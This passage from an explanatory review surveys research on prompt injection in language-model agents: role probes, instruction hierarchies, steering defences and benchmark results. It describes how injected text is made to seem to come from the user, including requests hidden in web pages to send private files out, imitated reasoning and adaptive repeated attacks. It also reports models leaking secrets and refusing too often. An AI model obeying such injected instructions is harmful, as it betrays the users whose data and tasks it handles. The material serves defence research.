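Every token in a chat has a marked role, given by the markers around it, and a perceived role, assigned by the model's internal state. The two can differ. In the web page example, the embedded instruction has the marked role "tool", but its perceived role may be "user".

### Recognising a role or recognising an attack

A model that ignores an embedded instruction may have perceived that the text came from a tool, or it may have recognised a familiar attack. Ye and colleagues call the first role perception and the second attack memorisation, a distinction they take from *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025).

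Memorisation fails on reworded attacks and can also make the assistant less useful, because users sometimes have good reasons to make the same requests as attackers, such as uploading a sensitive file. A model that judges by wording alone has to treat such a request the same way whether it comes from the user or from a web page.

Standard tests can't distinguish the two, because they always put the attack in the role with less authority. Wang and colleagues therefore tried the same text in both roles. They wrote system prompts for assistants in ten fields, each with a rule about what to refuse. A financial assistant, for instance, could give general tips but not recommend specific investments. Each user message asked for something the rule prohibited, and they added a sentence cancelling the rule either to that message or to the end of the system prompt.

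A developer may cancel the rule but a user may not, so a model that tracked roles would comply if the developer cancelled it and refuse if the user did. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 refused before and after fine-tuning meant to teach it that system instructions take priority over the user's.

| Model | Cancellation in the user's message | Cancellation in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 | 100% | 74% |
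| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The original model distinguished the roles to some extent, but the fine-tuned one hardly did. A standard test would have covered only the first column, where the fine-tuned model looks excellent.

Refusing in the second case isn't clearly wrong, since the system prompt then both states the rule and cancels it. The test also used only 50 samples and a model that is now old. Still, fine-tuning reduced the gap between the roles from 26 percentage points to less than one, which suggests that the model had learned to refuse whenever such a sentence appeared.

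### Training on harmless examples

To keep models from relying on memorised attacks, Wang and colleagues trained them only on harmless examples and then tested them on attacks. They mainly used Llama 3 8B and repeated the work on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each of the roughly 2,300 training examples had a task in the system prompt and a user message that could be read as either material for the task or a separate request. One system prompt asked whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user's message was "What if humans could live forever?", and the desired response was "Hypothetical" rather than a discussion of immortality.

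In this set-up, the user's text is always data. Real users do give instructions, but under this simplification, any response that follows instructions in the user's text is a failure to separate the roles.

In the tests, the system prompt told the model to grant access only to someone with the right password. The attacks came from Gandalf and Tensor Trust, two online games in which players try to trick a model. The table gives the share of attacks that Llama 3 8B resisted. The last column shows the effect of a later addition to the training data.

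| Attack | Before training | After training | After training with swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, extracting the system prompt | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| Tensor Trust, gaining access | 4% | 33% | 72% |

After the first round of training, the model still failed on some easy attacks. When a user asked it to check the grammar of the words "Access Granted", it did so and, in the process, output them. Its training had included similar tasks, but always in the system prompt. Wang and colleagues suspected that it had learned to obey certain types of task instead of a certain role.

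They tested this by swapping the contents of the system prompt and the user's message in held-out examples, so that the instruction and the data changed places. A model that used roles should have given different answers, but the tested model's answers stayed largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data removed much of the problem, as the last column shows.

### Nearness to the start of the text

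The retrained model had learned another shortcut. In all the examples so far, the system prompt contained only the key instruction, but real system prompts often open with general remarks or background. Wang and colleagues therefore put filler such as "You are an AI assistant" before the key instruction. In a simplified test, the model had to say whether the user's message contained a password, but the message was written to make the model begin its answer with some other word. Accuracy was 100% without filler and fell below 50% when the first filler sentences were added.

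The filler was inside the system message, with the correct markers around it, so it would not have affected a model that relied on the markers. The same kind of filler did much less harm when it came after the key instruction.

Filler adds meaning as well as distance, so the researchers also tested distance alone. In one version, they inserted blank tokens before the key instruction. In another, they left the text unchanged and raised the position numbers the model uses to encode the key instruction's position. As the instruction's distance from the start increased, the model gradually stopped treating it as an instruction in both versions.

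Wang and colleagues concluded that the model gave special authority to the opening tokens and treated all later text equally, whether from the system or the user. With filler in the opening position, the key instruction had no more authority than the attack. This shortcut affects which text counts as an instruction, so it goes beyond the general position bias that causal masking produces. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that models learn it easily because pretraining already makes them good at identifying the opening tokens, whereas chat markers are rare in pretraining.

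Training examples with filler before the key instruction reduced the problem, just as swapped examples had reduced the earlier one. But someone has to discover each shortcut before adding examples to counter it, and the model may learn a new one from the next training set.

### A gap in the position numbers

Wang and colleagues looked for a repair that didn't depend on finding every shortcut. They left a gap in the position numbers between the system prompt and the user's message. If the last system token has position k, the first user token gets position

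k + 1 + d

instead of k + 1. With a system prompt that ends at position 60 and a gap of 512, the user's message starts at 573. Numbering within each message continues as usual. The researchers then fine-tuned the models with these numbers.

A gap in position numbers between the system message and the user message shifts the number of every token after it, whereas role markers appear only at the edges of a message. Under rotary position encoding, the gap changes every attention score between a user token and a system token but not the scores within each message. Someone writing a message can't forge the gap, because software assigns the position numbers.

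The table gives the share of attacks resisted after fine-tuning on the original examples, without the swapped ones. The gap was 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma, the values that worked best on held-out examples.

| Attack | Llama, normal positions | Llama, gap | Gemma, normal positions | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
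| Tensor Trust, extracting the system prompt | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| Tensor Trust, gaining access | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped considerably against attempts to extract the system prompt, but Llama still failed against most attempts to gain access and did slightly worse on one type of attack. Training the vectors of the role markers instead changed the results by at most five percentage points. In tests of the start-of-text shortcut, models with the gap did better than the alternatives on every type of attack. Llama's accuracy on ordinary passwords was 96–97% with the gap and 98% without it.

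These experiments used two fairly small models and only two roles. Wang and colleagues did not test a numbering scheme for an agent's context, which may alternate between user messages, tool results and the model's own replies dozens of times.

### How role probes work

Wang and colleagues' evidence comes almost entirely from outputs, which can't show whether a model misjudged the source of a text or disregarded it. Ye and colleagues tried to find out with role probes, which estimate a token's perceived role from the model's internal vectors. They trained the probes as follows:

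1. They took 250 passages from large collections of text, mostly web pages, and avoided conversations.
2. They made five copies of each passage and put each copy inside the markers of a different role: system, user, assistant, reasoning or tool.
3. They ran the model on every copy and recorded the vector of each token in the passage, leaving out the markers themselves.
4. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict the role from the vector.

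For a token with vector h, the classifier gives role r the probability

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ),

where the sum runs over all the roles, and training sets the vector w and the number b for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the user role "Userness".

The researchers trained the probe on identical passages under different roles, so that only the markers differed. A probe trained on real chats would be misleading, because it could ignore the markers and identify user messages by the questions and requests they tend to contain. The researchers also added filler where necessary, so that a passage's position didn't reveal its role.

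They then applied the probes to a real conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. With the correct markers, the user's text averaged 74% on the user score and the assistant's text 96% on the assistant score. With all markers removed, the figures were 75% and 92%. When they put the whole conversation inside a single user message, the assistant's text still scored 92% for assistant and only 1% for user.

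The probes had learned only how markers change a model's vectors, yet they also responded to the style of text without markers. Ye and colleagues infer that markers and style change the same internal feature, and that style changes it more when the two conflict.

### User text under tool markers

The conflict between style and markers matters most for agents, because a typical injection is a request written in a user's style but placed inside a tool result. Ye and colleagues took user messages from 200 conversations and compared the role that four open models perceived when the messages were in user markers and when they were in tool markers.

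| Model | User score, user markers | User score, tool markers | Tool score, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The user score under tool markers was 76–88%. It would have been close to zero if the markers had determined the perceived role, but they lowered it by only 3 to 12 percentage points. The models also treated text that imitated their own reasoning as trustworthy.

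The test probably exaggerates the role confusion on a typical web page, because its tool markers enclosed a whole conversation and so the surrounding text also suggested a chat. In 100 attacks on an agent summarising a web page, the perceived role of the injected request was mixed. The request averaged 51% on the user score and 33% on the tool score.

Models can confuse roles even without an attacker. According to Ye and colleagues, Claude sometimes writes text that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as an instruction from the user. This could be dangerous in an agent that needs the user's permission for important actions, because the agent might mistake its own text for that permission.

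### Perceived role and the success of attacks

To test whether perceived role predicts behaviour, Ye and colleagues asked an agent based on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page containing a request to send a private file to an outside server. The request was always the same, but the text around it came from 212 templates. Some stated in plain words who was speaking, some imitated other models' chat formats, and 30 gave no information about the speaker.

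The researchers measured the user score of the request alone, before the agent wrote anything. Over 1,000 trials, the attack succeeded in 2% of cases in the group with the lowest scores and 70% in the group with the highest. The 24% of templates that attributed the request to the user accounted for all of the top 5% by user score.

Perhaps those templates were simply more persuasive. To check, Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that included both the user score U, from 0 to 1, and the role that the template claimed:

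log odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01·U + 0.84·(claims user) − 0.64·(claims tool)

Each bracket equals 1 if the template contains that claim and 0 if it doesn't. Among templates with the same claimed role, a rise of 0.1 in the user score multiplies the odds of success by exp(0.601), or about 1.8. This would raise a 20% chance of success to about 31%.

The regression shows that the score carries information beyond the claimed role. It doesn't show that the perceived role caused the agent to comply, because the wording changed along with the perceived role. Two templates that both name the user can differ in how clear, urgent or familiar they are. Those differences might raise the user score and separately make the agent more likely to comply.

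### Perceived system role and position

The probes also support Wang and colleagues' finding about the start of the text. Ye and colleagues removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, with its correct markers, at token 100. Unmarked text at the very beginning scored close to 100% for the system role, and the score fell steadily further into the text. The real system prompt scored about 5%, much like the unmarked text just before it.

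In normal use, the system prompt of gpt-oss-20b always comes first, so little in the model's training would have taught it to distinguish "system" from "early". But the perceived system role also faded as the prompt went on, even when the prompt was in its usual place. In this model, the later part of a long system prompt may therefore carry less authority than its markers indicate. Ye and colleagues didn't test other models, and they note that training on system prompts varies between models.

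Another experiment used 160 prompts in which the system and user instructions conflicted. The ratio of the system score to the user score predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. Perceived role therefore helps predict the outcome of ordinary conflicts as well as attacks, though far from perfectly.

### Changing the internal state instead of the words

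A more direct test of cause keeps the words fixed and changes the model's vectors. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft did this while developing the defence described in *CounterSteer* (2026). He trained his own role probes on two models, then steered the models by adding or subtracting a fixed vector at the tokens of the tool result.

The results on gpt-oss-20b partly support Ye and colleagues. Successful attacks had higher user scores than failed ones in all 12 layers tested, and steering along the line between "user" and "tool" changed the success rate. But in 96% of samples, the injected text looked more like tool output than the legitimate text beside it did. A higher user score made success more likely, but the injected text didn't have to look more like a user's message than the rest of the tool result did.

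On Qwen3-30B, the user score did not predict attack success, and steering along the same line at a comparable strength did not affect it. In essentially the same model, user text kept a user score of 76% under tool markers. A model can therefore show clear role confusion on the probes even when the user score does not explain which attacks succeed.

Russinovich found another direction that worked on Qwen3-30B. He took pairs of cases that differed in whether the model followed the injected instruction and calculated the difference between the two groups' average vectors. Adding this difference raised the injection success rate by 14 percentage points, and subtracting it made the model follow injections less often. The model's vectors evidently contain something that affects compliance, but on Qwen3-30B it isn't what the role probe measures.

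Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found a similar split in older and smaller models. They presented the same command, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise. Both versions were inside a user message, so "role" here means the command's function in the task, not its marked role. A probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of about 0.92 in both Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training.

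They then calculated a role direction, the difference between the average vectors for instructions and for data. In a simple test with Qwen, they took a prompt that called for a weather tool and one that called for a calculator, and copied only the component along this direction from one to the other. This changed the choice of tool in 82–98% of cases at layers 18 to 22 but never at layers 8 to 16, although the role could already be read at layers before those where the edits had strong effects. Both prompts were genuine requests, so the direction probably encodes more than role.

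The same role direction did little against realistic attacks. On AgentDojo tasks set in the workplace chat program Slack, editing Qwen's vectors along this direction left the attack success rate near the original 34.6%. Using a direction calculated from successful and failed attacks reduced the rate to 21.2%. In Llama, the rate was 32.5% without any edit, 31.6% with the role direction and 19.5% with the direction based on attack outcomes.

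Perceived role may still matter despite these failures. A probe finds a pattern that accompanies a role, but the model may use a different representation of the role when it acts, so changing the pattern may not change behaviour. This defence makes the theory harder to test, because researchers then can't use the probe's reading to identify or manipulate the cause. For now, the evidence that changing perceived role changes behaviour is strongest for gpt-oss-20b.

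### Attacks that change a detail of a legitimate action

Some injections leave the user's task in place and alter one detail, such as the address in an email the user asked the agent to send. Russinovich found that these attacks work differently. Probes on the injected text predicted whether the model would adopt the altered detail no better than chance (AUROC 0.527), but probes applied while the model was writing the detail into its tool call reached 0.82–0.90.

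In the successful cases, the model first quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and later adopted it. By then, the false detail was in text the model had written, which was correctly marked as the model's. Recognising the web page's source might not prevent this, because the model also has to keep track of where the detail came from as it reasons.

### Newer models and the limits of the probes

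Ye and colleagues applied their probes to four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, but they ran the agent trials and the position experiment only on gpt-oss-20b. The method works only if a linear classifier can separate the roles. All the models they tested separated user from assistant text well, but fewer separated reasoning clearly. They report that gpt-oss-20b is especially good in this respect, so their main example may be unusually favourable.

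Gupta and Tembey adapted the probes to two newer open models and measured how much an injected prompt resembled system text. The table shows how well this measure separates injected prompts from harmless inputs, as AUROC.

| Model | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 0.802 | 0.757 |

Perceived role was again more distinctive when the attack succeeded, though only slightly on Gemma. Both scores for successful attacks were below Attention Tracker's. The test isn't a strict replication, because it used the system score, whereas Ye and colleagues' agent trials used the user score. It also measured only an association.

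In their June 2026 write-up, Ye and colleagues report that leading closed models now mostly resist imitated reasoning, one form of role confusion. They believe the models have learned to discount reasoning that sounds unfamiliar, rather than to identify roles correctly. That would be a drawback, since a model's reasoning is useful only if the model can rely on it. But this explanation is a conjecture, because outside researchers can't run role probes on closed models.

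Ye and colleagues make the broader claim that current models resist injections by memorisation. They point out that human testers broke late-2025 models nearly every time, although the same models scored almost perfectly on fixed benchmarks. This shows that resistance depends heavily on wording, but it would also do so if models perceived roles imperfectly and testers rephrased an attack until its perceived role shifted far enough. Wang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 experiment is better evidence of memorisation because they moved the same sentence between roles. Researchers could run a similar test on current closed models without access to their internal states.

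## Which instruction wins when instructions conflict

A model can identify the source of every instruction correctly and still obey the wrong one, because it also has to rank them. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, under which the model should follow the instruction from the higher-ranking source when two conflict. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranks system messages first, then user messages, conversation history and tool output. OpenAI uses a slightly different order for its own models: system, developer, user, tool.

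### Following, ranking and ignoring

A model may break an instruction because it lacks the ability to follow it. Suppose the system prompt in the web page example limits every summary to 100 words, and the page lists 30 products. The model may write 130 words because it is bad at keeping count. Nothing in the input told it to exceed the limit, so this failure has nothing to do with which instruction has authority.

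The ranking of instructions matters when they conflict. Suppose the developer limits replies to 100 words and the user asks for every price on the page, which would take more. The developer's limit should prevail, and a helpful assistant would mention that it left some prices out. Neither instruction refers to the other, so the model has to detect the conflict before it can resolve it.

Ignoring an instruction that has no authority is a separate ability from resolving conflicts, because such an instruction may not conflict with any other. Suppose the 20 embedded tokens ask the assistant to end its summary with the shop's phone number. The assistant could include the number in a short summary and still satisfy both the developer and the user.

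Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, express the ranking as a formula. Let I be the set of all instructions in the context. The active instructions, which the model should follow, are

A = I \ {i ∈ I : some j ∈ I outranks i and conflicts with i}.

The model starts with every instruction and drops those that a higher-ranking one overrides. Taken literally, this rule would leave the phone number request active. To prevent this, Kariyappa and Suh also treat an action as a conflict if it goes beyond what higher-ranking sources have authorised. The phone number request is therefore dropped, because the user authorised only a summary.

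The user's request can also turn data into an instruction. Kariyappa and Suh describe an assistant whose system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company. An outsider emails to ask when the next model will come out. If the user asks for a summary of new emails, the assistant only has to report the question. If the user asks the assistant to answer new emails, the question becomes a request for a release date, which the system prompt forbids it to give.

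### OpenAI's rules on tool output

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives tool output no authority in the chain of command. By default, the model must treat any instruction inside a tool result, an attached file or quoted text as information. It should therefore leave out the phone number, even though including it would break no other rule.

The default allows delegation. A user can ask an agent to follow the setup steps in a README file, for example, though that request presumably wouldn't cover a step that uploads private files.

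### The first training method and early tests

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the hierarchy in 2024 and trained models on artificial conflicts in which the correct response followed the higher-ranking instruction. Zhang and colleagues point out that the tests covered only GPT models, unpublished data and instructions about safety. Such training can also teach a model to refuse a type of wording regardless of who it comes from, as happened with the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in the experiment that moved the same sentence between roles.

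Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested six models on harmless formatting conflicts. They combined 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as at least 10 sentences and fewer than 5. The system prompt contained one constraint, and the user's message contained the task and the other constraint. They also tested each pair with the constraints swapped, for a total of 1,200 prompts. A reply passed only if it met the system prompt's constraint, which a program could check.

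The models could usually follow a constraint given on its own, succeeding 74.8–90.8% of the time. The first three columns of the table are for short prompts. "With emphasis" means that the system prompt also told the model always to follow the constraint. The last column averages all the conflict set-ups, including longer prompts and versions that repeated the task in both messages.

| Model | One constraint | Conflict | Conflict, with emphasis | Average over all conflicts |
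|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 45.8% |
| Claude | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 9.6% |

Some replies met neither constraint, so a failure doesn't always mean that the user's constraint won. The set-up also favoured the user's constraint, which came later and was next to the task. Still, a model that reliably ranked the system prompt first would have followed its constraint anyway. GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in only 12.0% of replies, and Claude in 2.7%.

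Ordinary social cues sometimes had more effect than the system role. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a variant in which both constraints were in the user's message. One was attributed to someone senior, such as a chief executive, and the other to someone junior, such as an intern. With longer prompts, Llama 3.1 8B followed the senior person's constraint in 50.6% of cases, but the system prompt's constraint in only 10.8%. Placement probably explains part of the gap, because the senior person's constraint, unlike the system prompt's, was no further from the task than the constraint it conflicted with.

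Zhang and colleagues separated ranking from general ability more carefully. Their benchmark contains 3,538 examples from nine tasks, including formatting, translation, password protection and tool use. They merged all the instructions into one user message, spread them over several roles without a conflict, or spread them over several roles with a conflict. The table gives average scores for five of the 13 models.

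| Model | One message | Several roles, no conflict | Several roles, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o probably leads because OpenAI trained it on the hierarchy. But skill at one type of conflict didn't carry over to others. GPT-4o mini scored 95.5 when attackers tried to extract the system prompt, but 0 when a tool result contained an injected instruction. Zeng and colleagues note that stating the hierarchy in the prompt helped little. Under the strict scoring, a model lost points if it asked which instruction to follow or carried out both.

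### Training models to reason about conflicts

Early training taught models to map conflicting inputs directly to a response. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, wanted models to work out first who had issued each instruction and which took precedence. They used reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a reward more likely:

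1. They collected 7,192 pairs of system and user messages in which the system prompt set a constraint that a program could check.
2. In half the pairs, another language model rewrote the user's message to conflict with that constraint. For example, the system prompt asked for at least eight highlighted sections and the user asked for no special formatting.
3. The model in training wrote out its reasoning and then an answer.
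4. A program rewarded the answer if it met the system prompt's constraint.

The table shows scores on IHEval's conflicts. The "hint" is a system prompt that states the hierarchy and tells the model to think step by step about how the two messages relate.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and hint | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.2% | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1% | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
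| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.9% | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

The hint raised the newest model's score by 20 percentage points, whereas stating the hierarchy had hardly helped the older models in the original IHEval tests. A stronger model can probably make better use of the advice to reason. Training then added only 1.5 points to the newest model's score, but the smaller models gained much more from training than from the hint.

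Training with random rewards did not improve performance on IHEval, so the improvement came from rewarding correct rankings. Training all of the model's weights to imitate another model's reasoning also improved ranking, but substantially damaged general reasoning. Reinforcement learning reduced the success rate of some attacks by up to 20 points, even though the training data contained no safety examples. Zheng and colleagues say they can't yet tell how much of this reduction comes from the model refusing too often.

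OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes three obstacles: a model may fail because it can't follow the instruction, some conflicts are subtle, and the model can learn to refuse too much. The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on a dataset meant to address these problems, with new attacks generated during training. Its average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, while unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model also got the maximum score on an internal injection test, but that test used fixed attacks.

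Another approach is to make the two messages symmetrical. In an example from *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. Each message could be an instruction or the data for the other. The type of task therefore doesn't show which should win, so the model has to use each message's role, or the position that goes with that role. After training on such pairs, two models did about as well as before on benchmark questions without conflicts.

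### Newer models and harmless injections

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the security company HiddenLayer, give a broader picture of newer models in *IH-BENCHMARK*. They tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In 499 of these, the user tried to get the model to break a rule in the system prompt. In the other 1,824, a tool result contained an instruction that the user hadn't given. The last two columns of the table show how adding a detailed warning about injection to the system prompt changed the results for tool output.

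| Model | System over user | User over tool | Tool conflicts, no warning | Tool conflicts, detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 84.2% | 99.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.0% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% | 28.6% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
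| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 63.4% | 76.2% |

The models passed 96.6% of the system and user tests and 98.3% of the tool tests when the instructions did not conflict, so general ability explains little of the gap. Grok 4.20 followed the system prompt over the user but often followed tool output until the prompt included a warning. The warning barely changed Qwen3 235B's behaviour.

How often the models resisted an injected instruction depended heavily on its content. On average, they resisted 94.0% of instructions to close other customers' support tickets and 86.8% of those to reveal another ticket's details, but only 46.2% of instructions to add a disclaimer and 45.9% of those to change the language of the response.

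Adding a disclaimer or the shop's phone number usually doesn't stop the assistant from doing what the user asked. Models may have learned to recognise harmful actions without learning that instructions in tool output have no authority. But harmfulness can't fully explain the results, because models also resisted only 45.4% of instructions to misreport the source, which could seriously harm a user. The weakness isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every type of injected instruction.

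A model could pass some tests in this benchmark without being useful, because refusing was enough when a test only prohibited something. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) found that system prompts mainly changed how readily 13 models refused requests, with smaller and less consistent effects on how well the models distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones. Warnings about injection might likewise make a model more cautious without improving its judgement, though the paper's analysis didn't cover tool output.

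Real agents may also need more than four ranks, for instance when several sub-agents and databases supply text. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) cites results from ManyIH-Bench, which has 853 tasks with up to 12 privilege levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score of ten models, at 42.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 39.5%, despite scoring above 99% on tests with two levels.

### Where the ranking fails

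Kariyappa and Suh used models' written reasoning to sort failures to handle conflicting instructions into three types: the model overlooked an instruction, ranked the instructions wrongly, or ranked them correctly but did not follow that ranking in its response. They also lengthened the IHEval conflicts by inserting up to eight harmless exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting user message.

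Longer conversations generally led to more failures, especially with formatting rules. Without extra exchanges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed by ranking the instructions wrongly, but as conversations grew, it increasingly overlooked the system prompt's instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed the safety tests at the last stage.

In one failure of this last type, a user asked for pseudocode describing the system prompt. The model wrote in its reasoning that the response must not contain a secret code, then included the secret code in the pseudocode. The exact proportions are uncertain because a language model sorted the failures, and because written reasoning may not fully record how a model reaches its response.

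Another test supports the complaint that assistants stop following their system prompts in long conversations. The system prompt told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and the final message asked for French. The model followed the system prompt in 61.7% of cases after one inserted exchange and in none after eight. Yet when researchers asked it only to detect the conflict, it was almost always right, even in long conversations, so it could find the relevant instruction but didn't apply it.

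Kariyappa and Suh therefore gave the model a separate checking task. One version checks the input for conflicts while the model generates its main response. The other reviews the draft and has the model rewrite it if needed, which takes longer but can also catch a response that contradicts correct reasoning. The better version reduced failures on formatting rules by 81–99% across three models. In GPT-5.3, failures fell by 86% under fixed attacks but by only 45% under adaptive ones.

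Researchers can also change the outcome by editing a model's internal vectors. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that, of eight models, some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user and some showed no effect of role. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, but a linear classifier could predict from its residual stream which instruction it would follow. Steering along the directions such classifiers learned raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. That experiment covered only four formatting or style conflicts.

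Zeng and colleagues got larger gains by changing the values in the attention calculation. In a given head, token j contributes

aⱼ · (u · vⱼ)

to the score of the token the model is about to write. Here aⱼ is the attention weight, vⱼ is the value, and u is a vector that converts values into that token's score. Their method, V-Steer, adds up the contributions of each conflicting instruction. In heads where the user's instruction contributes more, it enlarges the values of the system prompt's instruction and shrinks those of the user's.

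On the short conflicts from *Control Illusion*, V-Steer raised the success rate of Llama 3.1 70B from 14.2% to 83.2% and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 6.8% to 83.5%. The models evidently retained enough information to follow the system prompt, but that information had too little influence on their output. However, V-Steer only works if the conflicting stretches of text are already identified. The location of an injection on a web page is usually unknown, and shrinking the values of the whole page could spoil the summary.

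### Training on more attacks

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests. The experiment, from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared two groups of trained agents with each other, so it doesn't show that training made agents easier to hijack than untrained ones.

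He et al. used two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each is a language model that learns to write injections through reinforcement learning and is rewarded when an attack works. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained separate copies of the target model on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by having them imitate correct runs.

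They tested the results on 40 new tasks with three attacks that hadn't appeared in training. One attack was fixed, and the other two revised the injection over about 250 attempts. The table shows how many tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
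| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Only the first row shows a substantial difference, and the other three differ by one or two tasks. According to Zorz, the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an untrained Qwen3-4B. The trained versions of that model therefore did better than the original, even in the worst case. The experiment suggests only that collecting more successful attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence.

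He and colleagues suspect that the attackers kept repeating a few strategies, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both attackers receive some encouragement to vary their output, but they can satisfy it by changing the wording. To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model rate how well each attacker's collection of strategies explained unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the rating for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rating for PISmith's stagnated or declined after the early rounds.

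Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards an attacker for finding new strategies, and its collection reached about 0.60. PIPETTE then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's task. Attacks that adapted over about 250 attempts still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model.

Making a model more robust can also make it less useful. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.2% of harmless AgentDojo tasks. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, it completed only 15.5%, a loss that outweighs the benefit of its lower hijacking rate. Qwen3-4B improved slightly when trained with PIPETTE, from 61.9% of harmless tasks to 65.0%.

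### Frontier models under repeated attack

An attacker can often try again, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. The table gives figures for several leading models. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, which quotes the model's February 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model). The rest come from the Opus 5 card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

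| Model | Test | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks, by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, added safeguards | not given | 57.1% in 200 |
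| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
| Muse Spark | Indirect injection benchmark | not given | 16.5% in 15 |
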